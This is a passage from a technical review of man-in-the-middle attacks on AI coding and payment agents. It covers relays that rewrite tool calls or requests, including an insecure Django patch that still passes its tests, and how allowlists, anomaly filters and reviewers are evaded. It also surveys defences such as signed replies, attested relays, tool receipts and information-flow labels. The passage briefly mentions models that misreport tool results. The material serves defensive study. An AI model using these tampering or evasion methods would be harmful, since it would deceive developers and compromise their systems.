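| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | recorded | recorded | recorded | none |

All these figures come from examples that the researchers generated with a program. The gate's perfect score also depends on the attacker not knowing about it. In a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate and used only sources on the approved list got past it every time. The blog post points out that the paper describes the gate once as checking only domains and once as checking packages too. The difference matters because a malicious package can come from the same trusted site as the real one.

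Anomaly screening is hard to use at its 89% detection rate because an agent that runs 500 harmless commands a day would set off more than 30 false alarms. When the researchers limited the false alarm rate to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced packages.

After an attack, the log can show which sessions and keys passed through a relay, but it doesn't block anything. It records what the agent received, so it contains the altered command, not the one the model wrote.

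*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested a similar approved list against a wider range of attacks. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and had a relay insert each into an agent's work on three real software tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The insertions ranged from replacing the model's whole reply to rewriting it to make the malicious call seem to belong. With Claude Code as the agent, the list blocked only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Of the calls it blocked, 30% to 44% were harmless.

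The gap between this result and the gate's 100% mostly reflects the choice of attacks. Liu and colleagues used commands that download or install something, which is what a gate checks. Of the 400 calls in the later study, 123 created or edited files, and a file with a deliberate bug may not mention any domain or package. The choice of attacks doesn't explain why the list's own rate varied. The list should give the same result for the same malicious call whatever text surrounds it, so the runs must have differed in some other respect.

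The study also tried a second model as a reviewer, which the agent reached directly rather than through the relay. The reviewer stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on which model was used and the type of insertion. Edits to existing files never triggered a review in these experiments.

Without such additions, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls in any mode tested. These modes included Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent is only supposed to read. That restriction is an instruction to the model in the prompt, so the program that executes the calls does not enforce it. Some other modes include an automatic review, but the review requests went through the same relay, which could tamper with them too.

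The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks the user for permission, because they wanted to test automatic behaviour. The results therefore don't show that human approval is useless, and a user who reads each command might well reject a strange download. Checking only the finished work is a less reliable way to spot the attack, since the malicious calls reduced the agents' task success by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

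### A patch that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues studied an attack in which the relay alters one edit to a program so that the program still works but becomes insecure. They call this the Relay Tampering Attack. The change is less conspicuous than a strange download, which is visible to someone who looks.

One example in the study uses a real bug in Django, a web framework. The model's correct fix kept a function that makes untrusted text safe to display on a web page. The relay changed one line so that the text reached the page unaltered, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the edit, all the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same happened with all five models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

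For the main experiment, the researchers took 18 Django bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks. In 12 of them they found a place where the relay could reliably make a harmful edit, which gave 60 combinations of bug and model. They also tested each model on 100 programming problems from the APPS collection. Public tests checked whether each program worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was secure. The table gives percentages. For APPS, the last column counts only programs that passed the public tests.

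| Interference | Django, passed public tests | Django, failed security test | APPS, passed public tests | APPS, failed security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 10.5 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| Prompt injection | 47.7 | 21.6 | 50.6 | 16.6 |
| Relay changes the request | 53.3 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Relay changes the reply | 51.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 99.7 |

The paper's text gives different figures for two of the baselines: 61.0% instead of 58.1% for Django without interference, and 12.4% instead of 16.6% for prompt injection on APPS. The second difference may come from counting all problems instead of only the programs that passed. With either Django baseline, the altered reply lowered the pass rate by less than ten points.

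Luo and colleagues write that the security test failed in 69.0% of the Django cases "with public tests still passing". Their table doesn't support this, because only 51.7% of the patches passed the public tests. If both rates refer to the same runs, the share of patches that passed the public tests but failed the security test is between 21% (69.0 + 51.7 − 100) and 51.7%. The 69.0% figure also leaves out the six bugs with no suitable place for an edit.

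On APPS, 62.4% of the problems ended with a program that passed the public tests, and 99.7% of those programs were insecure. So in about 62% of cases, the developer would have received a program with a hidden weakness and a report that it had passed the tests.

### Is the change really invisible?

A developer can't tell the altered run from an honest one by the tests. Luo and colleagues say the same of the agent's log and the list of changed lines, but that list contains the harmful line, and a reviewer who knows Django's security functions could recognise it. They concede that a program that inspects edits can catch some of the changes if it is adjusted to each project.

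The best general filter, which looks for improbable text, caught only 30% of the altered replies on APPS and 9% on Django when the researchers allowed false alarms in 5% of cases. Liu and colleagues' anomaly screening had caught far more, but it looked for suspicious commands, whereas an insecure line of code can look ordinary.

Luo and colleagues also argue that nobody can statistically distinguish altered replies from honest ones once the surrounding text is consistent. Their experiment partly contradicts this. A test that compares a model's replies with a set of known honest ones found a difference in 54.2% of the runs with altered replies, while it should give a false alarm in only about 5% of runs with honest replies. The test is too unreliable to decide whether an agent should run a particular command, but it could help someone audit a relay.

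Making the text consistent with the rewritten tool call takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles the number of tokens on the affected turns. A developer billed directly by the provider might notice the increase, but one who pays the relay sees only the relay's own figures.

### Comparison with prompt injection

To see whether the attack works outside programming, Luo and colleagues tested it on Agent Security Bench, which gives agents tasks in ten professional roles. The relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, averaged over the five models, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection has to get a trained model to misbehave, while the relay changes the call after the model has produced it. The figures show only that training a model to resist injection gives little protection against relay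 tampering. Defences built around prompts or data flow didn't stop it either.

The relay's success rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Such a wide range is odd, because the relay changes the model's reply only after the model has finished it. Claude may have stopped some of the attacks on later turns, but refusals don't explain the difference, since the paper reports that MiniMax refused more often than Claude.

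### Changes on the way to the model

A relay can also change the request. Suppose the agent sends the model some letters, one of which notes that an invoice is in dispute. The relay might delete that note, and the model then decides to pay. The agent receives the payment call exactly as the model wrote it, so a signature covering only the reply would confirm the call as genuine.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which a man in the middle made a model fail to recall simple facts by changing its input. *Injecting Falsehoods* studies this kind of attack, which needs no tools or agents and so also concerns people who just ask a model questions through a relay.

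Luo and colleagues conclude that changing the reply is the greater threat, but their results support this only for programming. On Agent Security Bench, changing the request succeeded in 98.9% of cases and changing the reply in 89.1%. Changing the request did worse than changing the reply on Django, and on APPS it produced no insecure programs. A model that has to write the harmful code may write secure code anyway, whereas a relay that edits the finished reply can insert the harmful code directly. Changing the request was also easier to detect afterwards. The statistical test found a difference in 90.0% of those runs.

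Some commercial relays appear to add text to requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues sent identical requests to the official providers and to 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. For one question, the provider reported 36 tokens and three of the relays reported more than 4,400.

A token surplus that stays the same from request to request is equally consistent with false accounting and with a hidden block of instructions, perhaps one that the relay's operator uses for a coding assistant. The researchers could compare the surplus with the account balance at only one of the five relays, which did charge the customer for the extra tokens. The charge doesn't show whether the relay sent those tokens to the model.

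### Relays with no confirmed injection

More reassuringly, Wu, Zhao and colleagues found no confirmed cases of the same 20 relays injecting malicious code. They asked for help with programming and software installation, screened 3,332 replies for suspicious packages, commands and addresses, and examined the flagged ones by hand. If the replies were independent of one another, the true injection rate on such requests is very probably below 0.09%.

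They are not independent, however, because a relay that injects code is likely to do it more than once, so the number of relays is a better guide to how surprising the result is. If 2.1% of relays injected code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random selection of 20 would contain no such relays about two times out of three (0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.65). The later study therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one.

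The two studies also looked at different markets and used different methods. Wu, Zhao and colleagues chose services with English websites that accept credit cards or PayPal. They sent these services single requests, without secrets or a working agent, and executed nothing. The relay that targeted only autonomous sessions on Rust or Go projects would probably have passed their test.

The researchers did find another problem with tool calls. Four relays returned calls even though the request had expressly forbidden the model to use tools. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all were for a dummy tool that did nothing. The official providers returned none, and neither did the relays when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The cause may have been a fault in translating between formats. An agent can catch this kind of error by itself because it knows which tools it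 allowed. But if it allowed payments, the same check won't catch a payment call with the wrong account number.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source relay program, in the public repository that Python developers install software from. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that the two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected login details and cryptocurrency wallets.

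Malicious code in the package caused the harm in this incident. It ran on the machines where people installed the package, and the reported damage was theft, although an attacker could also have used the code to rewrite tool calls. People sometimes cite the incident as an example of relay tampering. Liu and colleagues describe it as large-scale rewriting of tool calls, because an attacker who controls a relay's software could change every call that passes through. Luo and colleagues classify it differently, and their account fits the reported facts better.

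Accounts of how the attackers got in also differ. Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* attributes it to a publishing key that the attackers stole by first compromising the security scanner Trivy. If the key was stolen, developers got malicious code even though they installed the right package from the right source. Those who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe, as with postmark-mcp.

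A company that runs its own relay to avoid trusting a stranger's still has a valuable target to protect, because the relay holds the company's keys for every provider it uses. On October 1, 2026, a public database of Python security flaws added eleven entries for the relay software LiteLLM, most of them for flaws known since June. None of the entries lists version 1.97.0 or later as affected. One of the flaws let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. A thief with those keys could run models at the company's expense, but could not rewrite its agents' tool calls without also taking control of the relay.

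## Proving where data came from: signatures, receipts and attested relays

A relay can rewrite a payment call because the agent cannot check whether the call came from the model. A digital signature can provide that check, but it works less well for tools that have to change the data, such as the normaliser.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. But a hash sent with the data offers no protection against an attacker, who can change the data and compute a new hash to match.

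A keyed authentication code, usually an HMAC, is computed from the message and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't compute the right code for an altered message. The receiver needs the same key to check the code and could have produced it, so the code can't settle a dispute between sender and receiver. A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one private for signing and publishes the other, which lets anyone check that the signature came from the signer. A company can use HMAC among its own programs, but a model provider with many customers needs signatures.

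### Signing tool calls at the provider

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to expose changes made by a relay. A gateway at the provider signs each reply before the relay receives it. A shim, a small program beside the agent, checks the signature before the agent can run anything. The relay can still read enough of the traffic to forward it, and neither the agent nor the model needs any changes.

Signing the whole reply byte for byte would cause false rejections, because honest relays routinely change those bytes. They reorder a message's fields, remove spaces, or join up a reply that arrived in pieces. A payment call that lists the sum before the account number means the same as one that lists it afterwards, but the two have different hashes, so the shim would reject a valid call.

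sign-c therefore reduces the reply to a standard form, κ(c), before signing it. This form contains only the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing. The gateway then signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn within it, q the agent's request and c the execution-bearing field of the reply. The shim computes b again from what it sent and received. It passes the reply on only if the two versions of b are identical and the signature is valid.

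If the relay replaces the account number ending in 3301 with the one ending in 7745, the last part of b changes and the shim rejects the call. If the relay replays an old, genuine payment call, the call has the wrong session or turn. The hash of the request stops the relay from passing off a genuine answer to one request as the answer to another. The shim also signs each request, and the gateway checks the signature before the model sees the request.

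Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of original and altered replies to test how much of a reply should be signed. When the signature didn't cover the tool call, checking it detected none of the alterations. When the signature covered both the tool call and the model's text, the shim rejected every honest reply whose text the relay had reformatted.

### Why the shim needs a pinned policy

A relay can delete a signature even if it can't forge one. If the shim accepted unsigned replies because some providers don't sign theirs, the relay could remove the signature and change the account number, and the attack would succeed as before.

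The shim therefore has to know in advance that a provider signs its replies, and with which key. Luo and colleagues call this a pinned policy. The shim can fetch the policy and the key directly from the provider's website over TLS, or the developer can install them with the shim. They must not come through the relay, which could swap the key just as Mallory swapped Bob's.

Once the shim has a pinned policy, it rejects replies that have a missing or forged signature or that come from a different model with a different key. The relay can still block all traffic, but the user will notice.

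### How well sign-c worked

Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in banking, office work, team chat and travel. The relay's attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 74.6% of cases without a defence and in none with sign-c. The shim also rejected every altered reply the researchers replayed from their programming experiments, 353 from APPS and 58 from Django.

The shim didn't reject any of 694 unaltered AgentDojo replies, but its false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or two false rejections a day for an agent that makes 500 calls daily. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers used a single relay program, which only reordered fields and changed spacing. They acknowledge not testing replies reassembled from a stream or converted from one provider's format to another's. Many relays exist to do such conversions, and a conversion that gave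 a tool call a new identifier would make a legitimate reply fail the check.

The agent completed 80.9% of its tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% with no attack or defence. Most of the loss came from the team chat tasks, where the rate fell from 95.2% to 76.2%. If the shim made no false rejections, the reason for this drop is unclear. It amounts to only four of the 21 team chat tasks, so it could be chance.

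All the cryptography added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to reply. If the model replied in one second, the overhead would be 0.3%, still too little to notice.

sign-c has a gap in what it signs. The signature doesn't cover the model's text, so a relay could still alter a summary that the user reads, or that another model uses to approve a payment. The same may be true of requests. Luo and colleagues define the standard form by tool calls and a finish reason, which suits a reply better than a request full of letters. If the form leaves out a request's text, the relay could delete the note that an invoice is in dispute, and the signature would remain valid. sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway. It should prevent both changes, because encryption of this type also reveals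 tampering.

### Running the relay in attested hardware

sign-c needs the provider's cooperation. In these tests the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, needs the cooperation of the relay's operator instead, and the provider doesn't have to change anything.

AEGIS puts the part of the relay that handles readable messages into an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates so that even the owner of the machine can't look inside or change what runs there. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a distant client check which program is running. A session depends on four steps:

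1. The operator publishes the relay's source code and records it in a public log. Anyone who builds the program from this code gets exactly the same program, with the same hash.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program and saves its hash.
3. At the start of a session, a small program beside the agent requests an attestation. It checks that the hash is the one it saved, and that the attestation is fresh and belongs to this connection.
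4. Only then does the client send its request. The enclave forwards it to the provider unchanged and returns the reply unchanged.

The operator's software handles accounts and billing outside the enclave, where it sees encrypted traffic and the number of tokens used. It can choose a provider by name, but the providers' web addresses are part of the program that the client reviewed.

Xie and colleagues point out that existing enclave relays let the client check them only after it has sent its prompt, which is too late to protect any secrets in the prompt. They add that a signature on a complete reply can also come too late, because an agent that receives the reply in pieces may run a tool call before the signature arrives. sign-c avoids this only if the shim holds back each tool call until it has checked the signature, whereas AEGIS protects every piece as it arrives.

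### What AEGIS blocked and what users must still trust

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on both an ordinary relay and AEGIS: rewriting a command, swapping a software package, making changes only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on the ordinary relay and none worked on AEGIS. With AEGIS, the operator has no readable messages to search or rewrite, so the result doesn't depend on a detector that a cleverer attacker could evade.

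AEGIS completed all 300 requests that the researchers sent to three services. It added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including about 2 milliseconds for the enclave and its checks. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, such as one with several images.

The client still has to trust the relay's code, which is why Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434. To test whether a coding agent could review the code, they planted ten faults in a small version of the program. Codex found eight and Claude Code all ten. Ten faults are a small sample, and a malicious author would probably hide a fault better than researchers testing whether it can be found.

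The client must also trust the hardware, and researchers have broken enclave isolation. The enclave identifies the provider by an ordinary web certificate, so if a certificate authority issued a false one, an attacker could pose as the provider and receive the traffic.

AEGIS hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. Earlier research reconstructed text from the lengths of the pieces in which a model's reply arrives, and a relay's operator is well placed to do the same.

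The protection also ends at the next service. One of the three services in the test was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay. A developer who buys access through a chain of resellers would need each one to run something like AEGIS. Xie and colleagues describe how one enclave could check the next, but their prototype doesn't do this.

### Receipts for tool calls

Neither system would have protected the company from its normaliser, because the false account number comes from a tool and is already in the agent's data before any of that data reaches the relay. For tool calls, several researchers propose receipts, which are signed records of the tool the agent called, its input and its output, though what a receipt proves depends on who signs it.

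Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives this job to the agent's runtime, the ordinary program that executes the tool calls a model requests. After each call, the runtime computes

HMAC(key; receipt number, tool name, H(input), H(output), time)

The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. Basu uses the receipts to catch models that misreport their tools' results. In a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, such as a model claiming five emails when the tool had returned three.

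To check a count, the system compares the model's claim with a number stored in the receipt. Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the receipt, but the formula for the receipt's code doesn't include it. An intruder who can edit the stored receipts could therefore change the count without invalidating the code. A careless model can't do this because it can't edit receipts.

If malicious code gets into the runtime that holds the signing key, it can sign false receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore puts the key in a separate proxy between the agent and its tools. A second program compares the agent's claims with the proxy's receipts. In 60 test runs, it flagged 25 of the 26 false claims, but also 13 of the 34 true ones. These errors come from the language model needed to decide whether a sentence such as "I've updated the supplier's record" matches a receipt,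 not from the cryptography.

The runtime and the proxy can only sign what reaches them. If another proxy closer to the tool has already changed the account number, they will sign a receipt for the false number. A signature by the tool itself would expose that change. Signet, a project for MCP, has the server sign its responses with its own key.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello for agent owners who may not trust the company that runs their agent. Every service the agent calls signs a receipt for the request it received and the answer it gave, encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. A dishonest company can falsify its own records, but it can't falsify receipts from a service such as a bank because it doesn't have that service's signing key. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the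 time to send it to the log.

In the invoice example, a Sello receipt would normally contain only hashes of the payment request and the answer. If the owner knows exactly what the request should have been, they can hash it and see that it doesn't match the receipt, but they can't tell from the receipt which account got the money. They also find out only after the payment. An absence of receipts proves little, because the agent may have used a service that doesn't issue them, or the log may have withheld some.

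| Who signs | What a valid receipt proves | What it can reveal in the invoice example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | the runtime made this call and received this result | the model copied the account number wrongly | a change made before the result reached the runtime |
| The tool | the tool issued this result and nobody has changed it since | a proxy changed the number on its way to the agent | a number that the tool itself falsified |
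| The receiving service | the service received this request and gave this answer | the operator reported one payment but the agent requested another | anything the agent did without calling the service |

Valid receipts can also mislead if someone combines them wrongly, for example by presenting last month's genuine receipt as proof of this month's payment. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such swaps on agents that cite sources. When the system kept a citation and a separate log of the agent's actions, it detected 18% of the cases in which a claim had come from somewhere else. Giving both records the same run number raised this to 23%. When a single hash covered the claim, its source and the agent's actions up to that point, detection reached 99%. With this combined hash, the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps across all types.

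### Signing every step, as software builders do

If the invoice reader signs its output, even an honest normaliser breaks the signature by altering the record. The payment tool would then have to either reject every altered record, which would block all payments, or ignore broken signatures, which would remove the protection that signing was meant to provide.

Software developers have the same problem, because a finished program looks nothing like its source code. They address it by having every step sign a record of what it received and produced. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that *in-toto*, a widely used framework for this, lets a verifier check that the expected steps produced the software a user receives. SLSA, a standard for records of how software was built, uses the *in-toto* format for its statements. Sigstore makes signing easier by tying short-lived keys to identities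 that developers already have.

For the invoice, let d be the document, o₁ the reader's output and o₂ the normaliser's. Each tool signs a pair of hashes:

reader: ⟨H(d), H(o₁)⟩  normaliser: ⟨H(o₁), H(o₂)⟩

The payment tool hashes the record it received and compares the result with H(o₂). It then checks that both pairs contain the same H(o₁), and that each signature comes from the tool the company authorised for that step. If a proxy changes the number anywhere between the tools, one of these checks fails, but the normaliser can still remove spaces without causing a failure.

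In an agent, unlike in a software build, the model may copy a tool's result into the next call, and if it adds a space or drops a zero, the hashes no longer match. The runtime could pass the record directly between tools so the model doesn't have to copy it. Otherwise, the tools need a standard form that ignores harmless differences, like the one sign-c uses for tool calls.

Checking signatures is not enough on its own. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) built a program that uses signed test records to decide whether a company may release a new version of an AI system. They tried nine manipulations, such as presenting a record from an earlier version or having a team sign off its own work. The program stopped three of the nine when it checked only for a valid signature and a passing result. It stopped eight when it also checked who had signed the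 record, how old it was and exactly which inputs it covered.

The ninth manipulation involved an input nobody had declared. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla looked for this problem in 714 public data pipelines, where developers list the files that each step depends on. In 3.3% of 38,083 changes, the pipeline would have reused an old result even though code or settings missing from the list had changed. These were honest mistakes, and they affected 31% of the pipelines, but a malicious tool can leave out an input on purpose. The video-search tool in Li and Liao's experiments kept its rule for changing searches on the attacker's server, so the rule needn't appear in any record the tool signed.

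### A lying tool can sign a lie

If the normaliser itself swaps the account number and signs the hashes of both records, every signature is valid and every hash matches, but the money goes to the wrong account.

If the company has kept the data as well as the hashes, anyone can later use the signed records to see that the number was correct when it reached the normaliser and false when it left. The normaliser's operator can't blame a proxy, because only the operator has the key. That may deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but not an anonymous developer who can publish another tool under a new name.

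In this case the company could also prevent the payment. The normaliser should only remove spaces from the account number, so the payment tool can take the number that the reader signed, remove the spaces itself and compare the result with the normaliser's output. This works because the correct change is simple enough to repeat exactly, which isn't true of a summary of the supplier's letters.

Several of the proposals state this limit. Maxwell says the system does not protect against a server that reports success while lying about what it did. Hu and colleagues check separately whether records are intact and whether the evidence supports the claim. Their integrity checks rejected all 144 tampered records, but their test of support, a simple comparison of words, accepted all 16 claims written to resemble the source without following from it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026)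 says that signed build records do not automatically prove that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

A signature doesn't show why an agent made a call, either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes an HMAC check on calls to MCP tools. If a malicious server's response leads the agent to make a harmful call, the agent's own program sends that call as usual, so it gets a valid HMAC.

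Attested hardware can narrow the problem by showing what code a tool was built from. *Kettle* (2026) builds software inside an enclave and produces a signed statement that links the finished program to its exact source code. A reviewer could find the line in the normaliser's source that swaps the account number, and be sure that the program in use was built from that source. This wouldn't help with a tool that fetches its instructions from a server.

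*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tests a system that protects against tools whose published code hides something harmful. An agent used five such tools on seven document tasks, and the researchers detected no leak of the planted secrets. The protection raised median call times for ordinary MCP servers from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110, a much larger delay than checking a signature adds.

### What MCP, Agent2Agent and model providers offer

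The latest revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, adds a required field that marks a result as complete or as waiting for more input, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also documents how to attach identifiers that let developers follow a call through several systems. Neither addition authenticates the data. The normaliser's false record would still be marked as complete, and a proxy can copy an identifier onto an altered message.

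Message signing for MCP still comes from proposals outside the core protocol. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps each MCP message in a signed envelope, signs tool descriptions and blocks replayed messages. The proposal was last updated three weeks after MCP's July revision, and it still presents these features as an addition to MCP. It is an internet draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and the IETF's page for the March version listed no director responsible for it.

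*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes adding an HMAC to every message, along with a random number that the receiver accepts only once. This protects less well than sign-c against an attacker who deletes the HMACs. The client checks for missing HMACs only after it has received a valid one from that server, so an attacker present from the first connection can remove them undetected. If they disappear later, the client warns the user but does not block the message.

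*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) has the agent's host program check a signed statement about a server before connecting, and then allow only the tools on a fixed list. It doesn't change MCP's messages. This can keep out an unapproved server, but it doesn't stop an approved one from returning a false result. Microsoft's draft *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) includes message signing at a gateway between agents and servers. The gateway is itself an on-path component, and its signature can't show what happened to the data before it reached the gateway.

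Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different organisations find and message each other. Each agent publishes a card with its name, its skills and the address where it accepts work. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Version 0.3 of A2A added a field for signatures to the card.

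These signatures are optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the specification says agents "may" sign their cards and clients "should" check any signature present. An attacker can therefore delete the signature from a copied card, and a client without a pinned policy will treat it like any other unsigned card. A valid signature also covers only the card, so an attacker could still alter the messages the agents later send each other, as in the Agent-in-the-Middle attack.

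Signing every message is technically possible, and at least one protocol specifies it. UCP's *Message Signatures* describes how participants in an online purchase sign their messages using an existing web standard, which protects against impersonation, tampering and replay. Luo and colleagues doubt that this standard would work for tool calls that pass through a relay, because the standard can't handle the way relays reformat the calls.

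Model providers could adopt sign-c's method by adding one line to the header of each reply and publishing a key on their websites. When Luo and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, providers attached no signature or other integrity code that an agent could check. Nobody used the receipts that Figuera proposes either, since a service gains little by issuing them. Until signatures or receipts are adopted, developers can protect themselves from relays by connecting directly to the provider, but they lose the relay's advantages.

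## Limiting what altered data can do

Signatures can't stop a tool from returning false data, so some defences assume that some data in a chain will be false or hostile, and limit what that data can cause. Their designers were mostly concerned with indirect prompt injection, because training and filtering had failed to stop it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat a combination of two trained defences every time, and twelve other defences about as easily.

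### Writing the plan before reading the data

In the usual agent loop, the model reads a tool's result and then decides what to do next, so a sentence hidden in the result can change the decision. The Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023, splits the work between two models to prevent this. One model, the planner, can call tools but doesn't see untrusted data. It refers to each result by a variable name, which it passes to the next tool. The other model, which is quarantined, can read the contents, for example to summarise them, but can't call tools.

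CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has the planner write the whole plan as a program, based only on the user's request. While the program runs, CaMeL tracks the source of each value and uses it to decide whether a tool may receive that value. For the invoice example, the program might be:

1. record = read_invoice(file)
2. clean = normalise(record)
3. pay(clean.name, clean.sum, clean.account)

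If the invoice contains a hidden sentence that tells the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email. But if the normaliser replaces the account number, step 3 pays the wrong account. The attacker hasn't changed the plan, which was to pay whatever account the record contained, so only a rule about the account number could stop the payment.

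A fixed plan also rules out some tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define which ones. Let D be the set of possible states of the data that the tools can read, and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

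"Pay this invoice" is data-independent because the same three steps work for any invoice, whereas the right steps for "Do whatever is on my to-do list" depend on the list. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Luo and colleagues tested sign-c, and found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and over 40% of the tasks in banking and team chat depended on the data.

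### Labels and the lowest-trust rule

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before each tool call. The basic rule is that anything derived from several inputs is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. In symbols, ℓ(x) is the label of x, and ⊔ picks the less trusted of two labels:

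trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted  trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

When the agent calls a tool with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the result gets the label

ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊔ ℓ(stored data that the tool may read)

Here ℓ(call) is the label of the agent's decision to make the call. A model's output gets the lowest label of anything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output. A single untrusted email would therefore make every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but its later decisions are then untrusted.

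The developer decides which calls have serious consequences and what labels they require. For a payment, a sensible policy would require the decision to pay, the account number and the sum to be trusted, but allow an untrusted note to the supplier. The table shows how such a policy would handle the invoice.

| Step | What it depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to pay the invoice | the user | trusted |
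| The invoice arrives by email | an outside sender | untrusted |
| The invoice reader extracts the record | the invoice | untrusted |
| The normaliser reformats the record | the reader's record | untrusted |
| The agent decides to call the payment tool | the user's request, with the record hidden in a variable | trusted |
| The agent passes on the account number | the normaliser's record | untrusted |

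The decision passes the policy but the account number does not, so FIDES blocks the payment. The agent can then ask a person to approve it.

However, FIDES hasn't detected the fraud. It would also have stopped a payment to the correct account, because that number would have had the same label. FIDES can also let a false account number through. Suppose the invoice comes from an internal system that the company labels as trusted. The reader's record is then trusted, and so is the normaliser's, because the rule looks only at the inputs and the decision to call the tool. The company therefore pays the false account. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker controls some of the data but that the tools work as they should, so FIDES wasn't built to handle a malicious normaliser. A developer could cover this case by labelling all output from outside tools as untrusted, but FIDES would then block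 more payments.

FIDES also lets an untrusted answer influence a decision if the answer is short enough. The quarantined model can be limited to answering yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because one word can hardly contain an instruction. This works well against prompt injection but much less well against false data. For example, if the planner checks whether an invoice is in dispute, an attacker can succeed just by causing a false "no".

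### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

With GPT-4o, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
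| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. Many of the failures in banking were intended, because several tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. In other cases GPT-4o mixed up the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1, a better model, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

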